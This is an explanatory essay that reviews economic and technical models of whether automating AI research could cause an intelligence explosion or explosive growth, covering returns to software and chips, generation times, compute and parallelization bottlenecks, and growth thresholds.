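Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research productivity had risen 15 percent with each point, it would have grown more than ninefold between the two models. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is only 9 percent a point if AI gave them no advantage when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. That figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the engineers' work is only one of the inputs to research. By this rough calculation, AI progress was not yet self-sustaining.

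But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest models could therefore be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, the total only halves, and the acceleration then stops until AI learns to improve the other. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most become twice as fast.

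The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might keep getting better at improving algorithms, writing code and proving theorems, where it can check its own results, but improve only slowly at less orderly work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Software progress would then be explosive by any of the tests above, but economic growth might barely rise.

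### Adding chips

If software can't sustain acceleration alone, more and better chips might help sustain it. Forethought considers three feedback loops, assuming in each that AI has fully automated the work involved. AI can improve software, design better chips, and work with robots to build more chips.

| Feedback loop | Estimated r | Odds that it sustains acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, with a range of 0.5 to 2 | About 50% |
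| Chip technology | About 4 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | About 80% |

The estimate for chip technology starts from a historical r of about 5 for all spending on chip research. Forethought reduces this to 3 because thinking is only about 60 percent of that work. It then doubles the figure to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI, and cuts it to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. An estimate of 4 would normally leave little doubt that r exceeds 1, but Forethought puts the odds at only 65 percent, which shows how little it trusts the estimate. Many experts believe that current chip technology is approaching its physical limits.

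The argument for chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is already about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it. Scarce materials could lower it, although new technology has usually more than made up for scarcity.

Forethought adds the values of r together when several loops run at once. Software with an r of 0.7 and chip technology with an r of 0.5 would each slow down alone but accelerate together. Forethought estimates the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology combined, and about 90 percent for all three loops.

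These combined odds are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because the loops can fail for the same reasons. If greater intelligence doesn't help much with research, for instance, all of them become weaker. With independent loops, the chance that at least one of the first two could sustain acceleration alone would be 82.5 percent, rising to 96.5 percent for at least one of all three. Those figures don't include cases where the loops could sustain acceleration only in combination.

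The odds also leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower. Forethought calls the analysis a rough research note. Its 50 percent for software shouldn't gain much credibility from being close to Tadepalli's 49, because Forethought's figure is a judgment about a world where AI does all the research, while Tadepalli's counts simulations in which people always do some of it. Both also draw on some of the same data about past algorithms. The loop with the best odds is the slowest to start, because robots would first have to build chip factories, so it does little to support a forecast of superintelligence by 2028.

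## Find what limits the speed of AI research

The estimates of r assume that AI research speeds up whenever more AI researchers work on it. But these researchers also have to wait for training runs, divide up the work, run experiments and, for now, leave some tasks to people. Any of these constraints could stop acceleration, slow it so that the same progress takes longer, or cap the pace of progress, so that it accelerates freely until it nears some maximum. Even a capped pace can allow upheaval. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of ordinary AI progress every year.

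### The time round the loop

In Ord's A log A equation, A's growth rate keeps rising, but A is finite at every date. Suppose that dA/dt = 0.1 × A × log A, with time in years, and that A starts at about 2.72, where its natural logarithm is 1. At first, A grows at 10 percent a year. The growth rate is always 0.1 × log A, and log A itself grows by 10 percent a year, so the growth rate doubles every 6.9 years, to 20 percent, then 40, then 80. It eventually passes any fixed rate, so A eventually exceeds any quantity that grows exponentially.

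Ord thinks the A log A equation could apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others' discoveries spread. But if improvement is continuous, the equation covers only a narrow range of cases between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

In reality, improvement comes in steps, because a new AI system can't help with research until someone has designed, trained and tested it, which takes a period called the generation time. If A starts at 1 and each loop adds A squared, A rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A stays finite after any number of loops, whereas the continuous version of the equation reaches infinity in the time of a single loop.

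A can reach infinity by a finite date only if it grows without limit and infinitely many loops fit into the time available. Ord cites an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AIs would take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so the whole infinite series takes four years.

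Loops that keep getting shorter can still take infinitely long in total. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the loop), the first 10 loops take 35 months, the first 100 take 62 and the first 1,000 take 90. The total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many loops have finished, however large the gain from each loop.

In practice, every loop probably has a minimum length. Ord gives a range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for improving pretraining, to decades for replacing the process that prints today's most advanced chips. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains soon run out.

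A minimum generation time, like the fixed delay in Li and colleagues' model, prevents A from reaching infinity on a finite date, but growth can still accelerate, as it does when each loop adds A squared. If each loop multiplies A by the same factor, growth settles at a steady exponential rate. That rate could be very high, since an AI that doubled in capability every month would improve 4,096-fold in a year. Ord considers this second pattern quite plausible. Growth would accelerate while the loops shortened from human to machine speed, continue at a fast but steady rate, and level off as the AI approached the limits of its hardware, algorithms or training data.

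A few months of rising growth rates therefore don't show that a singularity is coming. If AI capability grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating without reaching infinity on any finite date. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Retraining from scratch

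A training run for a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025). If every new generation of AI needed such a run, retraining could limit how quickly new generations appear. However, better algorithms make training more efficient, and developers can use that efficiency to shorten the run instead of making the model smarter.

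On Forethought's central assumptions, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software research doubles. To double the pace of the whole loop, developers must also halve the training time, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The pace then doubles every six software doublings instead of every five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. This estimate assumes that a training run with half the computation can still use all the chips at once. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

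Forethought also ran a simple simulation, which gave longer delays. The table shows how many months pass between the full automation of AI research and the point where capability goes to infinity in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 | 16 |
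| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The simulation gives longer delays because it begins when research is already about ten times faster than today, while training runs in the 100-day case are still as long as they are now. The 20 percent figure assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up. Retraining therefore causes the most delay if automation arrives suddenly. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools and prompts, are large.

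The simulated AI reaches infinity at a finite date only because it retrains continuously, with no minimum length for a training run. Ord's result implies that any minimum would prevent this, although the first few years might look much the same.

### How many researchers can work at once

A carmaker can double its output by doubling its factories and workers, but doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some teams discover the same algorithms. Charles Jones's equation accounts for this by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ, that is below 1, but it puts no limit on what more researchers can achieve. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, so they would finish a year's work in under nine hours.

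In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many join the team, they won't succeed within ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. Better tools could raise the limit, such as an accurate simulator of the production line that would let the engineers test many changes at once.

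In Trammell's model, research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide, coordinate and combine their work. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example of such technology. What happens after automation depends on how fast it improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, the limit never matters and the usual conditions for an explosion apply.
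- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

In this model, an explosion still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, estimates of r from past data are little help in predicting what happens when researchers become abundant.

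AI research has two obstacles of this kind. Many calculations in a training run or experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at the same time but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. They can't instead try every possibility at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

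To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. The fixed period helps separate this effect from ideas getting harder to find over time. Researchers would then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that group size rises, which distinguishes his three cases. A test on a small model may be too optimistic, though, because experiments on the largest models take longer, which leaves time for fewer successive rounds.

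### Chips for experiments

Experiments need chips, so with a fixed stock of chips the question is whether more or better thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Progress can speed up until effort nears that ceiling, but then slows as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion in this case would require progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

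The maximum speed of software progress depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this maximum for unlimited AI labour and a fixed supply of chips, giving the two inputs equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
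|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one for American manufacturing is 0.7. An AI company may differ from a factory, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time. The more companies increased their computing power per employee in response, the easier it must be to replace one with the other.

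Their first estimate was 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. For the second, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If the price of chips halves but the largest run becomes ten times bigger, such an experiment costs five times as much. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

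Neither estimate is very reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold. They call this result qualitatively similar, but it no longer supports the claim that the inputs are strong substitutes. The second estimate has a deeper problem because they had no yearly data on computing power for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, so they can't measure how companies respond when such experiments become more expensive.

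The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio would bias the elasticity only if it was wrong by a factor that changed over the decade.

With an elasticity of exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but an explosion might still not happen. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort in this case. If chips are fixed, only the remaining third can grow, so the effective value of r falls by two-thirds. Their central estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, well below the threshold. By contrast, Forethought considers the returns comfortably high enough for an explosion at the same elasticity.

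Forethought's main reply to the objection is that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. That doesn't help if the experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs, but Forethought argues that algorithms kept improving over the previous ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence* adds that computing power for experiments varied about 100-million-fold over 13 years, while human labour varied only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become almost worthless at some point.

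The history of algorithms offers some evidence on the other side. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from small versions. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Although the share must have started at 1 percent or less, OpenAI is unlikely to have moved so many chips to AI labour if it needed only more experiments.

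Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so the limit would have little effect in the early stages of an explosion. This may understate the effect, because by Forethought's own formula a thousandfold increase in research labour speeds up progress about 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 but only about 10-fold at 0.83. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite limited computing power at 10 to 40 percent. An explosion here means that software multiplies effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

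Ho and Whitfill argue that better statistical analysis of the same data won't resolve the dispute and that researchers should run experiments. A company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare what they discover. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work as well in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better training data. Tests at the largest scale would be expensive because they require as much computing power as training a leading model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as using AI agents in place of human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

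### Research tasks that AI can't do

Even with plenty of chips, tasks that only people can do may slow research. In the model that the economist Benjamin Jones presents in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow research overall.

In his main example, a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two-thirds on people, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. With that elasticity, research resembles a project whose tasks must happen one after another, so the slow ones take up most of the time. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would speed up only 2.25-fold, because removing those tasks would make the project 1.5 times as fast and the money saved would pay for 1.5 times as many people on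 the rest. As in Tadepalli's model, the limit rises if AI takes over more of the human tasks.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Fastest possible progress with infinitely productive AI |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |
| 100 percent | No limit |

To speed up research tenfold, AI must therefore take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Above that share, the productivity required falls rapidly as AI takes over more tasks. In the model, machines must become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60 percent of human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80 percent.

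These figures are limits on the speed-up for a given research budget, and they describe the immediate effect, before ideas get harder to find. They also depend on the elasticity. Benjamin Jones bases his value on a study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median was about 0.5. But that study measured how people's contributions combine with one another, so applying it to people and AI is an extrapolation. As support, Jones points out that computers do in a minute regression calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, has not advanced nearly as dramatically.

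The limit should be looser in AI research than in drug development because more of the work is thinking and programming. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. But AI research also needs experiments, which take time even when AI designs and runs them, so chips and generation time would still limit progress even if AI automated every human task.

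### What could loosen the limits

Better research judgment would ease several of these limits, because a researcher who chooses better ideas needs fewer experiments and fewer colleagues. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Current AI has weak research judgment, as the *TASTE* results suggest, but Trammell expects that AI's judgment can improve much faster than people's.

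Machines may also coordinate more easily than people. Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could therefore bring a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. However, a one-time rise only postpones the limit. Once the number of AI researchers reaches the new limit, acceleration again depends on better coordination tools.

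Trammell also suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because the Einsteins would have thought too much alike. He expects that developers will eventually build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams do, though today's AI teams are much less varied than human ones.

Faster chips would shorten calculations that must run in sequence, which neither better coordination nor more ordinary chips can do. AI could design better chips for existing factories, without waiting decades for a new way of printing chips. But the factories would still have to make them, and Ord notes that each improvement in chips has required more researchers and more money than the last. Solomonoff derives a four-year singularity by assuming that neither obstacle matters and that each new generation of computers arrives in half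 the time of the one before.

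## Work out when automation makes the whole economy accelerate

Faster AI research speeds up the wider economy only if AI also takes over work elsewhere or its discoveries make other work more productive. But the basic mechanism by which automation accelerates growth doesn't require research. An economy can use its output to add machines but not people. Suppose machines earn 40 percent of all income, workers earn 60 percent, and the number of workers stays the same. In the standard growth model, doubling the machines then raises output by about 32 percent (2^0.4). The economy has 32 percent more to invest but twice as many machines to maintain, so growth from adding machines eventually stops.

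If machines can do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines doubles both output and investment, so growth doesn't slow down. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reduce this case to one number, A, which is how many machines a machine can build in a year. With A at 0.5, 40 percent of output invested, and 5 percent of machines wearing out each year, the stock of machines grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15 percent a year. Output soon grows at nearly the same rate because the human contribution becomes negligible.

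With A fixed, growth stays at 15 percent. If ordinary technical progress raises A by 1.5 percent a year, the growth rate rises, but takes about 38 years to reach 30 percent. Automating production therefore raises the growth rate a lot at once, but the rate then rises only slowly.

The whole economy can accelerate even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour rises above 1. Enough machines, perhaps a very large number, can then make up for any missing worker. Today the elasticity is 1 or lower. In nearly all of these models, the workers' share of income falls towards zero, although wages may still rise if output grows faster than that share shrinks.

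Cheap AI isn't necessary either. If a robot could do any job but cost $500,000 a year, nobody would buy it while the average job paid $50,000. But if wages grew 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stayed the same, it would become worth buying after about 116 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, whether or not current data suggest that it is near.

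Land and other natural resources could limit this process, since machines can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income below 5 percent and see no marked rise in it. If output depends on resources to that extent, and technology improves 1.3 percent a year, fully automating production raises steady growth from about 2 percent to 26 percent a year. Because resources are limited, growth then holds at that higher rate and doesn't keep accelerating.

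### What automating research adds

Research behaves differently because ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the returns to research are about a third for the economy as a whole. At that rate, doubling research effort eventually makes technology about 26 percent better (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26).

Suppose AI does all the research while people are still needed for production, and research effort doubles once. Technology improves by 26 percent, so output rises by 26 percent and can pay for 26 percent more machine researchers. Their work improves technology by another 8 percent, the next round adds less than 3 percent, and each later round adds less, leaving technology about 41 percent better than at the start. If the population grows 1 percent a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

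The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If that continued, there would be about 64 times as many virtual researchers after five years. They might work out how to automate production in that time, which would make the surge permanent.

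Returns to research might also be higher once machines do it. The average ability of researchers seems to have fallen as more people have gone into research, so past data understate what more researchers of the same quality could achieve. A company can copy its best AI researcher instead of hiring less able people. An estimate that corrects for the fall in ability puts the returns at three-fifths instead of a third.

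Market incentives could limit this acceleration. A firm that invents a better process profits from it only until a rival invents a better one. If automated research shortened that period too much, firms would invest less in research, and growth might not rise at all. In one model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, partly automating research even slows growth. Research might also need information that only real economic activity produces, such as how customers use a product, in which case even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for it.

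The table shows how growth behaves in the main cases.

| What machines take over | Other conditions | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Technology fixed | Much higher, then steady |
| Production | Technology improves at a steady rate | Much higher, and the growth rate keeps rising by a fixed percentage |
| Production | The same, with a limited role for natural resources | Much higher, then steady |
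| Research | Returns of about a third | A surge, then slightly higher than before |
| Research | Strong returns | Hyperbolic |
| Both | Ideas get harder to find, at almost any rate | Hyperbolic |

Full automation of both has such a large effect because it removes diminishing returns to machines in production. Growth then accelerates as long as more output can fund some technical progress.

### The case for explosive growth by 2100

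Davidson based his 2021 case on this last row. He asked readers to imagine that Google announces a robot that can do any human job for less money. More output could then lead to more labour, as it did before the demographic transition. Most of the growth models he examined, including some designed to explain the steady growth of the last century, predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour this well.

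He also doubts that steady growth is the natural state of an economy. In most models, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value, such as a growth exponent p of 1. He thinks the most plausible explanation for steady growth is that a steadily growing population supplied a steadily growing number of researchers. But population growth is slowing, so without advanced AI he expects economic growth to slow too.

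Davidson estimates a more than 10 percent chance of explosive growth this century. He multiplies a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that such AI would cause explosive growth. The result is a lower bound, though people sometimes mistake it for his best guess. His best guess, given in an appendix, is about a 30 percent chance of a period of more than ten years in which world output per person grows over 30 percent a year. He considers stagnation, with growth below 1.5 percent, somewhat more likely, at about 40 percent. He writes that the figures are "not at all robust" and that on another day he might have put the chance of explosive growth at 15 or 60 percent.

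Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by 2100. They cite Davidson's 30 percent as conditional on advanced AI having already arrived, but his appendix gives it as an overall probability. The two forecasts are therefore closer than their comparison implies.

They argue that full automation can make growth hyperbolic even if returns to machines diminish substantially. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when machines of every kind increase by 1 percent and technology stays the same. Growth is hyperbolic if β plus the returns to research exceeds 1. They use research returns of 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Fixed inputs such as land could therefore account for almost a third of output without preventing hyperbolic growth.

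Their other main argument assumes no technical progress at all and asks how quickly an economy could build digital workers. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and calculate that hardware with that capacity costs about $15,000. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost per digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. At $15,000 per worker, s has to be at least 20 percent, which is about what Western countries have historically saved. But if AI needed ten times as much computing power as the brain estimate, each worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire output. The calculation also assumes that machines lose much less than 30 percent of their value a year. A chip that lasted only four years would lose about 25 percent. On the other hand, hardware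 keeps getting cheaper, and the calculation holds its price constant.

### Investment that responds to AI

A fixed rate of investment is a weak point in such calculations, because people would probably invest more if machines became much more profitable. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that anyone can run online with their own assumptions, makes investment part of the problem. It connects three steps:

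- Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- Effective compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and effective compute used for running AI determines how many digital workers are available for those tasks.
- Digital workers, people and other machines produce output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

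In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each date to give people the most valuable consumption over time. If automation will make chips extremely productive in ten years, the planner cuts consumption now to build them early, which can bring rapid growth forward. But the model also makes it costly to expand chip production or other capital quickly, which limits how fast the planner can build.

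By default, the planner knows exactly how much computing power full automation requires, which no real investor does. Users can switch on uncertainty, so that investors start with a range of beliefs and revise them as AI improves, which would normally reduce early investment. Users can also make the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others, as private companies do. *GATE* offers two extreme assumptions about workers whose tasks AI takes over, either that they all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the workforce for good.

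*GATE* models how AI gets built more realistically than a single growth equation does, but it is less realistic about what AI does afterwards. It leaves out shortages of training data and all technical progress outside AI. It also doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so bookkeeping and plumbing differ only in how much computing power AI needs before it can do them. Before running the model, users therefore have to make their own assumption about whether robotics will delay growth.

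### The 2026 condition

The models above mostly ask what happens when machines can do nearly everything. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask how much partial automation is enough. In the simple version of their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, when

fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1 − a) × bA) > 1

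Each f is the share of tasks AI has automated in one of four areas: the production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and general research (A). Each b measures how fast ideas get harder to find in its field, and 1 − a is labour's share of income. 1/b is the return to research, so 1/bS plays the same role as r, the returns to software.

Davidson and colleagues take bS as 1, bH as 0.2 and bA as 3.1, with a labour share of about 0.6. At these values, doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of software, makes hardware 32 times as good, and makes general technology 25 percent better.

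Following a small increase once around the economy shows how the condition works. Suppose AI has automated 10 percent of tasks in every sector, and AI labour rises by 1 percent.

1. In production, the extra AI labour raises output by 0.06 percent, because AI does 10 percent of the work and labour accounts for 60 percent of output. The extra output pays for more machines of other kinds, which brings the gain to 0.10 percent.
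2. General research improves technology by about 0.03 percent, which raises output by another 0.05 percent once the economy has added machines to match.
3. The economy spends the additional output on chips, so it has about 0.15 percent more of them.
4. Software becomes 0.10 percent more efficient and hardware 0.50 percent, so each dollar's worth of chips can run more AI labour.

Together, these changes add about 0.75 percent to AI labour. The next round adds 0.57 percent and later rounds add less and less, so the initial 1 percent increase levels off at about 4 percent. If AI had automated 15 percent of tasks, the first round would have added 1.13 percent, the next would have added more, and growth would have kept accelerating. The threshold is the level of automation at which each round adds exactly as much as the one before.

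| What AI automates | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13 percent |
| Software and hardware research | 17 percent |
| Hardware research only | 20 percent |
| Software research only | Even 100 percent only reaches the edge |
| Production only | Even 100 percent only reaches the edge |
| General research only | Impossible (100 percent gives a total of 0.54) |

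The bottom rows match Trammell and Korinek's results. Automating all production gives fast but steady growth if technology stands still, and automating general research alone isn't enough to cause an explosion. In the model, several feedbacks that are each too weak alone can also cause an explosion together.

Growth also rises unevenly as automation approaches the threshold. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating 13 percent makes growth explosive. An economy could therefore be more than halfway to the threshold while its growth still looks good but not exceptional.

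### Why hardware counts for so much

Hardware has the largest weight because chips improved very quickly relative to the amount of research that went into them. Chip efficiency doubled roughly every 18 months for decades, while the number of chip researchers grew only a fifth as fast. This gives a return of 5, and therefore a bH of 0.2. Davidson and colleagues write in their column that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a production task, but the formula gives five times with these inputs. They may have meant the ratio of hardware research to general research, which is about nine.

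Trammell and Korinek warn that a return of 5 is valid only if chip research gained nothing from progress in other industries. It surely did gain, because chipmakers use lasers, chemicals and design software that other firms helped to develop. A calculation that counts only chip researchers wrongly attributes the gains from all of this work to them. The full model of Davidson and colleagues allows research in one field to help another, but the simple condition treats the fields separately. If half of the measured return came from elsewhere, automating chip research alone would achieve only half as much.

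The next table recalculates the thresholds with different returns.

| Return to hardware research | Return to software research | All four sectors | Software and hardware | Hardware only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 13 percent | 17 percent | 20 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 14 percent | 18 percent | 20 percent |
| 2.5 | 1 | 20 percent | 29 percent | 40 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 28 percent | 50 percent | Only reaches the edge |

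The returns to software are much debated but hardly affect the 13 percent figure, whereas the returns to hardware can double it. Past returns may be a poor guide to future ones as chips approach their physical limits. If the estimate of three-fifths is right, general research matters more than the table suggests. Automating all of it would then reach the threshold for acceleration by itself, since 0.6 divided by a labour share of 0.6 is 1.

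Even so, the threshold stays below 30 percent in every row. Dropping the assumption that tasks combine with an elasticity of 1 would change it much more.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. They calibrated it to recent trends in AI. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year.

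The formula gives this economy a total of about 1.33. Software research contributes 1, which is exactly the threshold for a singularity, and the 5 percent automation elsewhere contributes 0.33, three-quarters of it from hardware research. If the returns to software were below about 0.67, which is within Forethought's range of 0.5 to 2, the total would fall below 1 and there would be no singularity.

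The short timescale depends on both the starting speed and the score. The simulation assumes the automation, so it does not forecast when the six years would begin. A claim about the 2030s needs a separate argument that, by then, AI will have fully automated software research and begun to do a meaningful part of the work in chip design, laboratories and ordinary businesses.

The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) that these "weak links" would restrain explosive growth. Korinek has worked on models with and without bottlenecks. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches only 15 percent a year by 2030. Their model includes less of the feedback from research and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 instead of 1.

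## Weigh the reasons growth may stay moderate

Economists who expect moderate growth mostly point to bottlenecks, which the six-year simulation leaves out. Charles Jones explains the economic idea of a weak link with the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which the failure of one rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle although almost everything else on board worked. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he also points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. US growth stayed near 2 percent a year over that period.

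### When half the economy becomes nearly free

Suppose people spend half their money on goods and services AI can produce, such as software and advice, and half on those it can't, such as nursing and building. The elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5, as in the earlier two-task economy. AI then makes the first group steadily cheaper, while output of the second stays the same.

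| Output of AI's half | Total output | Share of spending that goes to AI's half |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 50 percent |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 9 percent |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 1 percent |
| Unlimited | 2 | Almost nothing |

As advice gets cheaper, people buy more of it but spend less on it in total, so their money moves to nursing and building. Once 99 percent of spending goes there, further progress in AI adds little to growth. If the whole change took 15 years, it would add about 4.7 percent a year to growth over that period, and then the boost would end.

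The doubling assumes that the people and equipment AI replaces do nothing else. If they all moved to nursing and building and were equally productive there, output would quadruple, or grow 9.7 percent a year over the same 15 years. In this example, finding new work for displaced workers therefore multiplies output by as much as the free software and advice do.

Jones and Tonetti make the same calculation with an elasticity of 0.3, their preferred value. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 2 percent. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise it by a little under 20 percent. Both figures also assume that all other work stays fixed. If everything AI replaces moved into other work, the gain from free cognitive work would be nearly 80 percent.

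### How Jones and Tonetti measure past bottlenecks

Official statistics record output, wages and capital, but not which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that have always been essential to an industry, and to estimate how automated each one was at different dates. For US private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

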